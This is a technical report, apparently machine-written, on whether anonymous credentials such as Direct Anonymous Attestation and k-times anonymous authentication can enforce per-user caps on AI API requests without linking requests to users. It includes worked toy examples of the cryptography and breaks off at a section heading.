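# Unlinkable per-user usage quotas for AI model APIs: can anonymous credentials cap abuse without identifying users?

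## Usage caps, accounts and what unlinkable means

An unlinkable usage quota lets an online service limit each user's usage without learning who the user is or which requests came from the same person. It relies on anonymous credentials, in which a user obtains a signed secret from one party and later proves to another that they have it, without revealing anything else. Cloudflare's engineering post *Anonymous credentials* (2025) traces the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum in 1985. Direct Anonymous Attestation, a 2004 scheme, applied it to security chips in personal computers.

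Companies that sell access to large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, limit use through accounts, so every request is linked to a customer. Whether anonymous credentials could limit use instead depends on what the accounts are for, and accounts serve several purposes.

### A request today

A program usually reaches a large model through an application programming interface (API). It sends the provider a prompt and a key, a secret string that the provider gave the customer. The key identifies the customer's account, which is linked to a means of payment. Before the model runs, the provider's servers compare the account's recent use with a cap, the most requests or usage allowed in a period such as a minute or a day. The program gets an error if the account is over the cap; otherwise, the model answers and the provider keeps a log.

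These caps apply to customers, who may not be individual people. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets them for each organisation. OpenAI sets them for organisations and projects, and says explicitly that they do not apply per user. Google counts usage by project, so creating more keys does not raise a customer's limit. The allowances are large. On the lowest of Anthropic's three standard tiers, an organisation may send 4,000 requests a minute to the model Claude Fable 5.2 and spend $500 a month. On the highest, it may send 13,000 a minute and spend $200,000 a month. Anthropic also counts the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The industry calls these tokens, but cryptographers use that word for something else, so this report calls them "text tokens".

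New customers start with lower usage limits. Anthropic describes this as a defence against fraud and abuse, and raises the limits as a customer builds up a history. Google requires $100 in payments and a three-day wait for its second paid tier, and $1,000 and thirty days for its third. The time and money needed to get a trusted account therefore help hold abusers back, in addition to the cap itself.

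By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but they are still not anonymous, because the API key identifies their organisation.

### What providers ask of users

OpenAI no longer requires a phone number to open a ChatGPT account, but it does require one to generate a first API key, according to its *What does phone verification look like?*. Some models and features require further verification, which OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes. An individual may have to show a physical government-issued identity document and, on request, a selfie; OpenAI does not accept scans or mobile driving licences. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents, which OpenAI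 may check against public records. One person can verify only one account or organisation. Anyone who fails verification keeps their existing access.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* sets out much the same demands, and a contractor named Persona carries out the checks. Persona holds the images, but Anthropic can open the records, for instance to review an appeal. It is unclear how often users have to verify their identity. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the June policy change concerned a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. Anthropic itself lists a wider set of occasions for verification: access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures. Google's published conditions for its paid tiers depend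 on a billing account and a record of payment.

Chatbots require less from users than APIs do. *ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that relays prompts through volunteers' accounts. It includes a survey of ten popular chatbots as of May 2025. Three of them (DeepSeek, Claude and Poe) always required a login, and the other seven required one only for full use.

Two rules from November 2026 cover more than individual users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic bars users in unsupported regions and any entity that people or organisations there control or majority-own, wherever the entity operates. An email address or credit card can't establish who owns or controls an entity. OpenAI now reviews services that pass on direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before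 Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that an app that only builds a model into its own features does not need this approval on that ground alone. Many people therefore use these models through another company's account, and the provider may know the company well but the person hardly at all.

### Two aims, and three requests

The provider wants no user to get more than K requests accepted in any time window. The user wants nobody to be able to link their requests to their name or to each other. An account meets the provider's aim but not the user's, because the servers have to link requests to the same account to count them.

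Suppose a hospital pharmacist sends a model three requests in one evening: a question about two interacting drugs, a draft complaint about a ward manager, and a question about a child's seizures. With an ordinary account, the log links all three to the pharmacist's name. Replacing the name with a permanent code, such as user_4471, is called pseudonymity. The log still shows that one person wrote all three requests, and the complaint narrows that person down to a handful of staff. Anyone who works out who wrote the complaint also learns about the child's seizures.

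A request is anonymous if the provider cannot single out its sender within some group, called the anonymity set. Requests are unlinkable if the provider cannot tell whether they came from the same person. If the pharmacist's requests are unlinkable, the complaint may still reveal who wrote it, but the provider cannot tell that the same person sent the other two, including the question about seizures.

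Pseudonymity is already common practice. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require that developers attach a stable "safety identifier" for the end user to each request, made by hashing a username or email address (scrambling it with a fixed one-way rule). Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, documentation for a service that routes requests to many models, also lists Anthropic and Meta as recipients of these identifiers. The identifier lets OpenAI block one misbehaving end user rather than a whole company. But it gives users little privacy, because a party with a list of likely email addresses can often match a plain hash to its owner. Even an identifier that could not be traced to its owner would still link all of that user's requests.

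Anonymity also comes in degrees. Pham and colleagues, in the ProxyGPT paper, use a standard measure. If the provider assigns probability pᵢ to the idea that user i, out of n suspects, sent a request, then

degree of anonymity = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ n.

The degree of anonymity is 1 when the provider can only guess at random and 0 when it is certain. (The paper's prose reverses the two ends, but the formula gives this reading.) A high score can overstate how well a user is hidden. Suppose there are 1,000 suspects, with half the probability on one person and the rest spread evenly over the other 999. The degree of anonymity is about 0.60, yet a provider that accused the leading suspect would be right half the time.

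The same paper distinguishes application-level identity, such as an email address, phone number or device fingerprint, from network-level identity, such as an internet address. An anonymous credential can replace only application-level identity, so a user who presents one from a home connection hides rather little, because their internet address is still visible.

The provider also has reasons other than counting to link requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, as when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards. Even an effective usage cap does not address that concern.

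### Roles, and who may collude

Every scheme has a user and three other roles. The attester checks the user or the user's device before the user receives a token or credential. The issuer signs either a token, which is a value the user can use once, as in the internet standard Privacy Pass, or a credential, from which the user can make many unlinkable proofs. Each use of a credential is called a presentation. The verifier checks the token or proof sent with a request, and for model APIs the verifier is usually the AI provider.

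In Cloudflare's example, an AI agent visits a website. The website is the verifier, and the AI platform is the attester, vouching that each of its users draws no more than, say, 100 tokens an hour. When the model itself is being protected, the AI company is the verifier instead. It may also hold all three roles at once, since it already has accounts to check people against. Separation of roles then gives users no protection, and their privacy depends entirely on the cryptography.

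Designers therefore assume that the issuer and verifier share records. In two newer schemes that Cloudflare describes, the issuer and verifier must hold the same private key, so treating them as independent would make no sense.

| Who works together | What must still hold | What the credential scheme cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and verifier | They cannot match a presentation to its issuance or to another presentation | Guesses from timing, internet address or prompt text |
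| Attester, issuer and verifier | The same, although the attester may know names | They know who enrolled, and when |
| Several users | Together, m credentials yield at most m × K requests | Users lending or selling spare allowance |
| A user and a dishonest attester | Each credential still stops at K | One person holding many credentials |

Cloudflare relies on reputation to guard against dishonest attesters. An issuer can stop trusting an attester that lets too many tokens through.

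### What a scheme must guarantee

The cap must hold even when users cheat. The verifier accepts at most mK presentations in one window from a group of users with m credentials, no matter how they pool their secrets, except with negligible probability.

Cryptographers define unlinkability with a game. An adversary who runs both the issuer and the verifier picks two honest users. A fair coin decides which of them makes the next presentation, and the adversary guesses which one it was. The scheme is unlinkable if no adversary with feasible computing power can guess correctly with probability noticeably above one half. Both users must have allowance left, because otherwise the adversary could tell which one made the presentation. They must also look the same to the verifier. A user with a visible cap of 50 and a user with a visible cap of 5,000 are in different anonymity sets.

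The game covers only the presentation, so a scheme can satisfy the definition even if the pharmacist can still be identified by writing style. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) matched anonymised conversations to known users from the text alone, with much more success for programmers using coding agents than for people in general chat.

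Finally, it must be impossible to frame an honest user. Even if the issuer, the verifier and all other users conspire, they must not be able to produce a presentation that points to someone who did not make it, or false evidence that someone exceeded the cap. This matters once overuse carries a penalty. Safety identifiers lack this protection. The developer chooses the string, and nothing in it proves that the named end user sent the request, so a careless or malicious developer could attach one customer's identifier to another's prompts. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

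### The tools

A commitment is a string that hides a user's secret number s and prevents the user from later revealing a different number in its place. A common form is C = gˢhʳ, where g and h are public elements of a suitable group and r is a random number that hides s. To reveal a different number, the user would need to know which power of g equals h, which is infeasible to compute in such a group.

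A blind signature is a signature on a message that the signer does not see. In the version based on RSA, a long-established signature method, all arithmetic is modulo a large public number. The user multiplies the message x by rᵉ, where r is random and e is the issuer's public exponent. The issuer raises the result to the power d, its private exponent, and returns xᵈr. The user divides by r to get xᵈ, an ordinary signature on x. The issuer knows how many signatures it gave each user, which is enough to enforce a cap, but it cannot recognise any of them later.

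A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A proof meets this standard if the verifier could have fabricated a convincing record of the exchange alone, without the secret, because the verifier then learns nothing about the secret from the real record. Without showing a number or the issuer's signature on it, a user can prove that they know the number and that the issuer signed it.

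A keyed pseudorandom function always gives the same output for the same key and input, but the output looks random to anyone without the key. This makes anonymous counting possible. If the cap is 100 requests a day, the user's software feeds its secret key, the date and a serial number from 1 to 100 into the function, and sends the result as a tag with each request. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the issuer signed the key and that the serial number is in range. The verifier stores the day's tags and rejects repeats. It can't tell whether two different tags came from the same person, but a 101st request would have to reuse a serial number and so repeat a tag. Such schemes count in fixed windows, like Google's daily quota, which resets at midnight Pacific time, rather than refilling continuously like Anthropic's limits.

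The remaining tools are hardware. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip or firmware component that stores keys and signs statements with them. It is designed to keep the keys from leaving, so that a user cannot copy one credential onto many machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including whoever operates it. A TEE could count requests on the user's device without letting the user alter the count, or hide prompts from staff in the provider's data centre. Remote attestation lets a distant party check such hardware. The device signs a digest of the software it is running, using a key the manufacturer vouches for. If each chip always signs with its own key, every signature identifies the chip, so the user is only pseudonymous. Direct Anonymous Attestation was designed to fix this. An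 attestation is still only as reliable as the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering, whereas a blind signature stays blind whoever built the computer that made it.

### Credentials and people

None of these tools reveals whether a credential's owner enrolled once or fifty times. Someone who enrols fifty times (a Sybil attack) can make fifty times the quota of requests without breaking any of the guarantees above. Accounts have the same weakness. OpenAI warns developers that blocking an end user's identifier works only if they can stop that user from opening a new account, and it tries to address the problem with identity documents, letting each person verify only one account. Cryptography can cap requests per credential, but capping them per person also requires tying credentials to people, through a passport, a phone number, a payment history or a purchased chip, and the cap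 can be no more reliable than that tie.

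## How Direct Anonymous Attestation works

A service that ties credentials to purchased chips can use Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is.

### Why an ordinary certificate will not do

Every TPM holds an endorsement key, a key pair whose public half the manufacturer has certified. Signing with that key would identify the chip every time. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) discusses putting the same secret key in every chip instead. Verifiers could not tell these chips apart, but once someone extracted the key from one chip and published it, software could pass as a real chip.

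The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that specifies TPMs, first chose to rely on a trusted third party called a Privacy CA (certification authority). The chip makes a fresh key, called an attestation identity key, and sends it to the Privacy CA, using its endorsement key to show that the fresh key came from that chip. If the endorsement key is on the Privacy CA's list of valid chips, the Privacy CA certifies the fresh key. The chip then shows the certificate to the verifier, which learns only that some genuine chip holds the fresh key.

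This moves the privacy problem to the Privacy CA, which can link every fresh key to its chip. If it colludes with a verifier, or its records leak, the verifier can identify the chip. The Privacy CA must also be available for every transaction, yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022), a specification from an industry body for login standards, adds that these records might attract attackers.

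### The 2004 scheme

Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, removed the need to involve the third party in each attestation. The chip gets a signature from an issuer once, then proves directly to each verifier that it has that signature. The scheme resembles a group signature, which shows that some member of a group signed a message. Group signatures usually let an authority identify the signer, but in DAA nobody can, not even the issuer. A user and a verifier can still agree to make certain signatures linkable, and verifiers can recognise signatures made with a secret that someone has extracted and published.

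The Trusted Computing Group adopted the scheme for version 1.2 of the TPM. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, reports that manufacturers had built DAA into millions of chips by 2017.

The original version uses RSA-style arithmetic. The chip's secret is a number f of about 208 bits, and the issuer's signature on it consists of three numbers A, e and v that satisfy, in simplified form,

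Aᵉ Rᶠ Sᵛ = Z (mod n),

where R, S, Z and the 2,048-bit modulus n are public. The chip proves in zero knowledge that it and its host, the computer around it, have numbers that fit this equation. Smyth, Ryan and Chen, in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, later found a privacy flaw in this version that an eavesdropper could exploit, and repaired it.

DAA can also be built on elliptic curves, which allow much shorter numbers. *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation and a Concrete Scheme from Pairings* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) presents an early scheme of this kind. *On the Design and Implementation of an Efficient DAA Scheme* (Chen, Page and Smart, 2009) modifies an existing one to make it more efficient. The FIDO algorithm belongs to the same family, and its steps are short enough to follow in full.

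### Join: a signature on a hidden secret

The scheme needs two groups of the same large prime order p, and a function e, called a pairing, that takes one element from each. For B in the first group and P in the second, it satisfies

e(Bᵃ, Pᵇ) = e(B, P)ᵃᵇ.

A pairing lets anyone check how hidden exponents are related without learning the exponents. The issuer picks two private numbers, x and y, and publishes X = Pˣ and Y = Pʸ. Together, X and Y form the group public key, which is the same for every chip in the group.

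Join then runs once in the life of a chip:

1. The issuer sends a random number m. Both sides hash m to an element B of the first group.
2. The chip picks a random secret f, which never leaves it, and sends Q = Bᶠ. Recovering f from B and Q means computing a discrete logarithm, which is infeasible in a group of this size.
3. The chip proves that it knows f. It picks a random r, computes U = Bʳ, hashes U with the other public values to get a number c, and sends c and s = r + cf (mod p). The issuer computes BˢQ⁻ᶜ, which comes to U if the chip has calculated honestly, and checks that the hash gives c again. The random r masks f, so s does not reveal it.
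4. The issuer checks, usually through the endorsement key, that Q came from a genuine chip that has not joined before.
5. The issuer computes A = B^(1/y) and C = (A·Q)ˣ. The credential is (A, B, C, Q). If the chip is a TPM that joins remotely, the issuer encrypts the credential so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can unlock it.
6. The device checks that e(A, Y) = e(B, P) and e(C, P) = e(A·Q, X).

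Both equations follow from how the issuer computed A and C. In the first, for example, the exponents 1/y and y cancel. The issuer has now signed f without seeing it, because f entered the calculation only through Q. Forging a credential is infeasible under the LRSW assumption, which is roughly that someone without x and y cannot make a credential for a new secret, even if they have valid credentials for many other secrets of their choice.

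Join is not anonymous, because the issuer sees the endorsement key and can record which chip received which credential. Privacy depends on the issuer being unable to use that record to link later signatures to the chip.

### Sign and Verify: a new disguise each time

A device that showed (A, B, C, Q) itself would be recognisable at once. So for every signature it picks a new random number u and sends

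R = Aᵘ, S = Bᵘ, T = Cᵘ, W = Qᵘ.

Both pairing equations still hold for the new values, because both sides are raised to the power u. W also still equals Sᶠ. The chip proves that it knows this f as it did in Join, but now includes a message in the hash, which turns the proof into a signature on that message. The message can be a fresh attestation identity key, in which case the DAA signature replaces the Privacy CA's certificate.

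The verifier checks the proof, then tests whether e(R, Y) = e(S, P) and e(T, P) = e(R·W, X). It also compares W with S^(f′) for each f′ on a list of secrets known to have leaked. The verifier needs the group public key but no help from the issuer. On a 256-bit curve, the whole signature is 356 bytes.

Suppose the issuer and the verifier pool their records to find out who signed. They have B and Q = Bᶠ from Join, stored beside the chip's identity. They also have S = Bᵘ and W from the signature. W equals Bᵘᶠ if this chip signed, and contains a different secret if another chip did. To tell which, they would have to distinguish Bᵘᶠ from an unrelated element, given only B, Bᶠ and Bᵘ. The decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption is that no feasible computation can do this.

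The pairing would undermine that assumption if both of its inputs came from the same group, because anyone could then compare e(B, W) with e(Q, S) and identify the signer. DAA therefore needs curves on which the two groups differ and nobody knows an efficient way to map elements of the first to the second.

Even a perfect signature hides a chip only among the members of its group, known as its anonymity set. FIDO requires a separate issuer key for each device model, so the verifier learns the model, and the owner of a rare model has a small anonymity set. Some versions of DAA also let a device choose to disclose attributes in its credential, such as an expiry date, and each disclosure shrinks the set further.

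A TPM is a small, slow chip, so the host does as much of the work as possible. The host can do the whole step involving u, and the chip does only the calculations that involve f. The host cannot sign without the chip, but it can reveal its user's identity because it relays all the chip's messages and could attach a name to them. Designers accept this because no protocol inside the chip could prevent it.

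### Basenames: choosing what can be linked

Some verifiers need to recognise a returning chip. For this, DAA uses a basename, a public string such as the verifier's name. A hash function H turns the string into a group element, and the chip sends the pseudonym

K = H(basename)ᶠ

with its signature. A single proof covers both K and W, so the chip cannot use one secret for its credential and another for its pseudonym. FIDO leaves out the basename and K. Its devices make a separate login key for each site, and its designers wanted attestation to be just as unlinkable.

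K depends only on H(basename) and f, so a chip that signs twice with the same basename produces the same K. Two chips with different secrets always produce different values of K for that basename, because the group has prime order.

Two basenames hash to two different elements, g₁ and g₂, where g₂ = g₁ᵃ for some exponent a that nobody knows. The chip's two pseudonyms are K₁ = g₁ᶠ and K₂ = g₂ᶠ = g₁ᵃᶠ. To link them, a verifier who has g₁, g₁ᵃ and g₁ᶠ would have to distinguish g₁ᵃᶠ from a random element, which the DDH assumption rules out. The hash function is essential because a verifier that could choose g₁ and g₂ itself would know a, and could test whether K₁ᵃ = K₂. Security proofs therefore treat H as a truly random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

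The basename determines the degree of privacy. If all verifiers shared one permanent basename, each chip would have a single pseudonym everywhere. Camenisch gives the example of a different basename for each verifier and day, which makes signatures linkable only if they were made for the same verifier on the same day. If the chip uses a fresh random base each time, nobody can link any of its signatures. Even with a daily basename, the hospital pharmacist's three requests in one evening would be linkable, since all three would carry the same K.

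Camenisch and colleagues define two relevant guarantees. An attacker who controls n enrolled chips can produce signatures with at most n different pseudonyms for any one basename, so basenames are a natural starting point for counting requests. Even a dishonest issuer cannot make a signature that links to an honest chip's pseudonym.

### A toy example

This example uses the group of powers of 2 modulo 23, which are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18. Exponents are reduced modulo 11. A group with only 11 elements is completely insecure, but it lets anyone check the arithmetic by hand. Real DAA groups have about 2²⁵⁶ elements or more.

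Suppose H sends the basename "provider, Monday" to 4 and "provider, Tuesday" to 13. Two chips have the secrets 3 and 7.

| Chip | Secret f | Monday's K = 4ᶠ mod 23 | Tuesday's K = 13ᶠ mod 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| Second | 7 | 8 | 9 |

If the first chip signs twice on Monday, the verifier receives 18 both times and can tell that the same chip made both signatures. On Tuesday it receives 12 and 9. To link the two days, it would have to work out which of these came from the chip that produced 18 on Monday.

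In a group this small, the verifier can find f by trying exponents. The powers of 4 mod 23 begin 4, 16, 18, so f is 3, and 13³ mod 23 is 12, which links the two pseudonyms. The verifier can also link them without finding f, because 13 = 4⁹ mod 23 and 18⁹ mod 23 is 12. In a real group, trying exponents would take far too long, and the hash function prevents anyone from knowing an exponent like the 9 used here.

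The first chip must also prove that its pseudonym contains the same secret as its credential. Say the disguised credential includes S = 3 and W = 3³ = 4. The chip picks r = 5 and computes 4⁵ = 12 and 3⁵ = 13. If the hash gives c = 4, the chip replies with s = 5 + 4 × 3 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The verifier then makes two checks:

- for the pseudonym, 4⁶ = 12 × 18⁴, as both sides equal 2;
- for the credential, 3⁶ = 13 × 4⁴, as both sides equal 16.

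The same s has to pass both. A chip that used two different secrets could manage this for only one of the 11 possible values of c, and in a real group for one of about 2²⁵⁶. (The example leaves out the issuer's signature, because this group has no suitable pairing.)

### Intel's version and its withdrawal

Ernie Brickell, who co-authored the 2004 scheme, developed Intel's variant, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), with Jiangtao Li. *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing* gives the example of a service that wants to send a high-definition film to a genuine device but not to a software simulator. Each EPID signature includes a pair (B, Bᶠ) with a random B, so signatures are unlinkable by default. EPID's main addition to the 2004 scheme is a way to revoke a chip using one of its past signatures, without knowing the chip's secret.

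Intel used EPID for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), its trusted execution environment. Each processor had its own signing key within an EPID group. According to Intel, the service that received a processor's attestation sent it to the company, which checked that a member of a valid group had signed it. The signature did not identify the processor, but every check again involved a central party, which the 2004 design had avoided.

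Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* reports that the company shut down this service on 2 April 2025. It was the best-known deployment of DAA outside the TPM. Intel had already dropped EPID from the third generation of its Xeon Scalable server processors, explaining that data-centre customers wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. Its stated reasons also include the age of its products, but not any failure of EPID's cryptography. According to Intel's *Attestation Services*, SGX now supports only attestation with ECDSA, an ordinary signature method that, unlike DAA, gives the signer no anonymity.

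### Repairing TPM 2.0

A TPM 2.0 chip produces only the core proof that it knows the secret f, and the host builds the rest of the DAA scheme around that proof. One chip can therefore support several schemes, but the interface had two flaws, which other researchers had pointed out before 2017. Camenisch and colleagues showed that the proposed fixes either caused new problems or were impractical, and designed a repair that needed only small changes to existing commands.

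One flaw concerned forgery. Chen and Li had published a proof that a host could not sign a message without the chip's approval, but the proof was wrong, and the interface seemed to make a correct one impossible. An earlier fix had the chip add its own random number to each hash. This made a proof possible, but the number became part of the signature, so a subverted chip could hide its identity or secret key there without the host noticing.

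In the repaired version, the chip and the host choose the number together. The chip picks nₜ and sends the host only a hash of it, so that it cannot change nₜ later. The host then picks nₕ, and the signature uses the bitwise XOR, nₜ ⊕ nₕ. If the host picks nₕ at random, the result is also random, so the chip cannot hide a message in it.

The other, more damaging flaw let the host give the chip any group element and get it back raised to the power f. These answers leaked enough information about f to reduce the security of a 256-bit curve from the intended 128 bits to 85, so an attack would take about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. An attacker who took over a computer could also use the flaw to find out which old anonymous signatures it had made.

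The repaired chip accepts only a string and hashes it to a group element itself, so a host can no longer choose elements with a useful structure. Issuers had usually chosen B directly, which this chip does not allow. Camenisch and colleagues therefore derived B from a hash of the issuer's random number m, as in the first step of Join above. They also put a 0 in front of strings used for joining and a 1 in front of basenames. Without these prefixes, a basename equal to m would give K = Bᶠ = Q, the value that the issuer had stored beside the chip's identity.

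Finally, the secret f becomes the sum of one number held by the chip and another held by the host. Together with the shared random number, this split keeps signatures anonymous even if the chip is malicious, as long as the host is honest.

They proved the resulting schemes secure under the DDH assumption, a further assumption about forging credentials, and the random oracle model. Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016), in *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*, found errors in the earlier proofs of several schemes from another branch of the family. Such errors remove much of the reason to trust a scheme, although they don't by themselves give an attacker a way to break it.

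When the 2017 paper appeared, the Trusted Computing Group had accepted some of the changes and was reviewing the rest. Not every version of DAA includes the repair. In the FIDO Alliance's 2022 algorithm, B comes from a hash, but the device alone chooses the extra random number, so, according to the specification, anonymity requires both the device and its host software to be honest. The algorithm can run on TPM 2.0 chips but does not fix their weaknesses.

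### Availability and standards

Many computers with a TPM may be unable to run DAA. According to the change history in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft, version 1.05 stopped requiring TPMs in personal computers to support the elliptic-curve DAA algorithm, its 256-bit curve or the command that begins a DAA signature. A service that required DAA would therefore have to find out which users' machines still support it.

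FIDO puts the curve's strength at about 96 bits, following advances in attacks on pairing-friendly curves, and advises against using it. Larger curves restore the security margin against ordinary computers but not against quantum computers. *Direct anonymous attestation from lattices* proposes a version built on lattice problems, which researchers expect to resist quantum attack, and describes it as the first of its kind. A large quantum computer would endanger old signatures as well as new ones, because anyone who had stored the pairs S and W = Sᶠ could use it to compute f and link every signature from the same chip.

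The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a general architecture for remote attestation in which a verifier can identify each device uniquely. The draft *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) adds a DAA issuer to this architecture. During Join, the issuer examines a device's evidence and decides whether to grant a credential. After that, the issuer vouches only for the group public key, which replaces individual device identities.

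The draft requires one key pair per group. It doesn't specify how to form groups, but they must be large enough for anonymity. The evidence must not identify the device either, because an unusual combination of software could reveal which machine it is even when the signature is anonymous. The draft lists one implementation, an open-source library for TPM 2.0 that Ubitech maintains, and gives its maturity as "production".

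Version 09 of the draft by Birkholz and colleagues is dated 2 March 2026 and expired on 3 September. IETF drafts expire after six months unless they are renewed, so the expiry does not mean the IETF rejected it. The IETF's record still shows the draft in working group last call, the round of comments before a draft leaves the group that wrote it, and the IETF has not published it as a finished document.

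## Turning anonymous attestation into a request cap

With a daily basename, a DAA chip has one pseudonym a day for each verifier, so the verifier can count the chip's requests only by linking them. To allow up to 100 unlinkable requests a day, the scheme must give the chip exactly 100 pseudonyms a day, which it can do by adding a counter to the basename. The chip signs its first request under "provider, Monday, 0", its second under "provider, Monday, 1", and so on up to 99. Each string produces a different pseudonym, which serves as the request's tag, and the verifier refuses any tag it has already seen that day.

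Cryptographers call the general method periodic k-times anonymous authentication. "Periodic" means that the count resets in each window. The method needs only a secret that an issuer has signed and a way to prove facts about that secret, so it works without a security chip or DAA.

### What the user proves

Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, set out the statement in compact form. The window t, the cap K and the issuer's group public key are public. The user has a secret key usk, a credential for that key and a counter cnt. With each request the user sends the tag

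h = PRF(t, cnt ‖ usk),

where PRF is a pseudorandom function and ‖ joins two strings. A zero-knowledge proof accompanies the tag and shows that

- the user knows a usk and a cnt that give h for the current window t;
- cnt is less than K;
- the issuer has enrolled the holder of that usk.

The verifier accepts a valid proof if h is not yet on its list for the window.

Each condition prevents one kind of cheating. Without the first, a user could send random strings as tags, and they would all look fresh. Without the second, the counter could exceed K. Without the third, a user who ran out of requests could make up a new secret. The function has only K permitted inputs for a given t and usk.

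### A day of 100 requests each

If the cap is 100 requests a day and a million people have enrolled, they can produce at most 100 million tags a day. At 32 bytes each, the list takes up 3.2 GB, which fits in the memory of one ordinary server. The structure that makes lookups fast needs some extra memory. STAR's list uses about 50 bytes per tag, which would bring the total to 5 GB. At midnight t changes, every user's counter returns to 0, and the verifier deletes the whole list, because no valid proof for the new day can contain an old tag.

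By evening, one of these users has spent counters 0 to 99 and wants to send request 101. Honest software stops here. Modified software can try several things:

- It can use counter 100. The claim that the counter is below 100 is then false, and a valid proof of a false claim is infeasible to produce.
- It can use counter 37 again, but the tag is then identical to the one the verifier stored that morning.
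- It can use tomorrow's date. The verifier checks the proof against today's and rejects it.
- It can generate a new secret key, but the issuer has not signed that key.

The verifier has to look up a tag and store it in one atomic step. Otherwise a user could send the same tag to two of the verifier's servers at once, and both might accept it.

Reusing counter 37 also reduces the user's privacy, because the verifier can tell that the same person sent both the morning's request and this one. In the construction above, the verifier learns nothing more, but in the early schemes it also learned who the person was.

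### Naming the overspender

In 2004, Teranishi, Furukawa and Sako, in *k-Times Anonymous Authentication*, proposed a scheme for uses such as electronic voting and free trials of films and music. A user who joins obtains a secret number x and publishes bˣ, where b is a public group element, beside their name on a public list. Each provider announces its own cap k. A hash function turns the provider's name, the cap and each number i from 1 to k into a pair of group elements, tᵢ and uᵢ. For each request, the provider sends a random number r and the user returns

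τ = tᵢˣ and σ = (bʳuᵢ)ˣ,

with a proof that both are correct for some i up to k. The proof hides i itself. If the provider could see that a request was somebody's fifth, it could rule out everyone who had not already made exactly four.

Someone who uses the same i twice sends the same τ both times. The provider's random numbers r and r′ differ, so dividing one σ by the other gives (bˣ)^(r−r′). From this anyone can compute bˣ and find the name beside it on the public list. Nobody, including the authority that enrolled the users, can identify a person who stays within the cap.

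Teranishi and colleagues considered using DAA but rejected it because it did not support multiple uses and could not identify cheaters. Adding a counter to the basename solves the first problem. Their own scheme was a poor fit for a daily quota because it counted uses over the whole life of a membership, and the work per request grew with k, the number of uses allowed. In 2006, Teranishi and Sako's *k-times Anonymous Authentication with a Constant Proving Cost* removed that growth.

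The same year, Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, introduced a cap that refills in every window. One of their examples was a computer game whose publisher wants to stop a million people from playing on one licence without learning who is playing. The user has a secret key, a matching public key pk and a random seed s. The issuer signs the secret key and the seed without seeing either. For request i in window t, the verifier sends a random number R and the user replies with

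S = fₛ(0, t, i) and E = pk · fₛ(1, t, i)^R,

where fₛ is a pseudorandom function with key s. S is the tag. E contains the user's public key, multiplied by a mask that looks random to the verifier. If the user repeats i in the same window, S repeats as well, and the verifier now has two values of E that use the same fₛ(1, t, i) with different exponents. It can solve for both unknowns:

fₛ(1, t, i) = (E / E′)^(1/(R−R′)) and pk = E / fₛ(1, t, i)^R.

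For example, suppose the group is the powers of 2 modulo 23, the public key is 16, and fₛ(1, t, i) is 3. If the verifier picks R = 2, the user sends E = 16 × 3² = 6. If the user then repeats the counter and the verifier picks R′ = 3, the user sends E′ = 16 × 3³ = 18. The verifier can now divide 18 by 6 to get 3, then divide 6 by 3² to get the public key, 16. After the first request, the verifier has only the number 6, which could come from any public key in the group.

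Camenisch and colleagues also greatly reduced the computation needed. An earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen allowed one request per window and took 57 + 68k exponentiations, where 2⁻ᵏ is the chance of cheating successfully, or 2,777 for a chance of about one in a trillion. The 2006 scheme took 13 for the same task, or 35 with a cap above one, although each of these computes a product of several powers and so takes a little more work.

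Optionally, the issuer and verifiers can trace all of an overspender's past and future requests. This is a severe penalty for what may be an accident. The paper's example is a sensor that resets and loses the record of having sent its reading, and a laptop restored from a backup could overspend in much the same way. Another option, "glitch protection", lets the verifier recognise every repeat but keeps the user anonymous until the repeats exceed a set number.

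A verifier can also use the time window, t, to identify users. If it gives one person a slightly different value of t, it can recognise that person's requests. If it reuses an old value, an honest user's new tags look like repeats and can expose their public key. The user's software therefore has to check t against its own clock and reject any value earlier than the last one it accepted.

Most later systems refuse a repeated tag without identifying the overspender. This is enough for an AI provider that checks every tag before running the model, because the extra request gets no answer. Identifying the overspender is more useful where many verifiers accept requests independently and compare their lists of tags afterwards.

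### DAA in a browser

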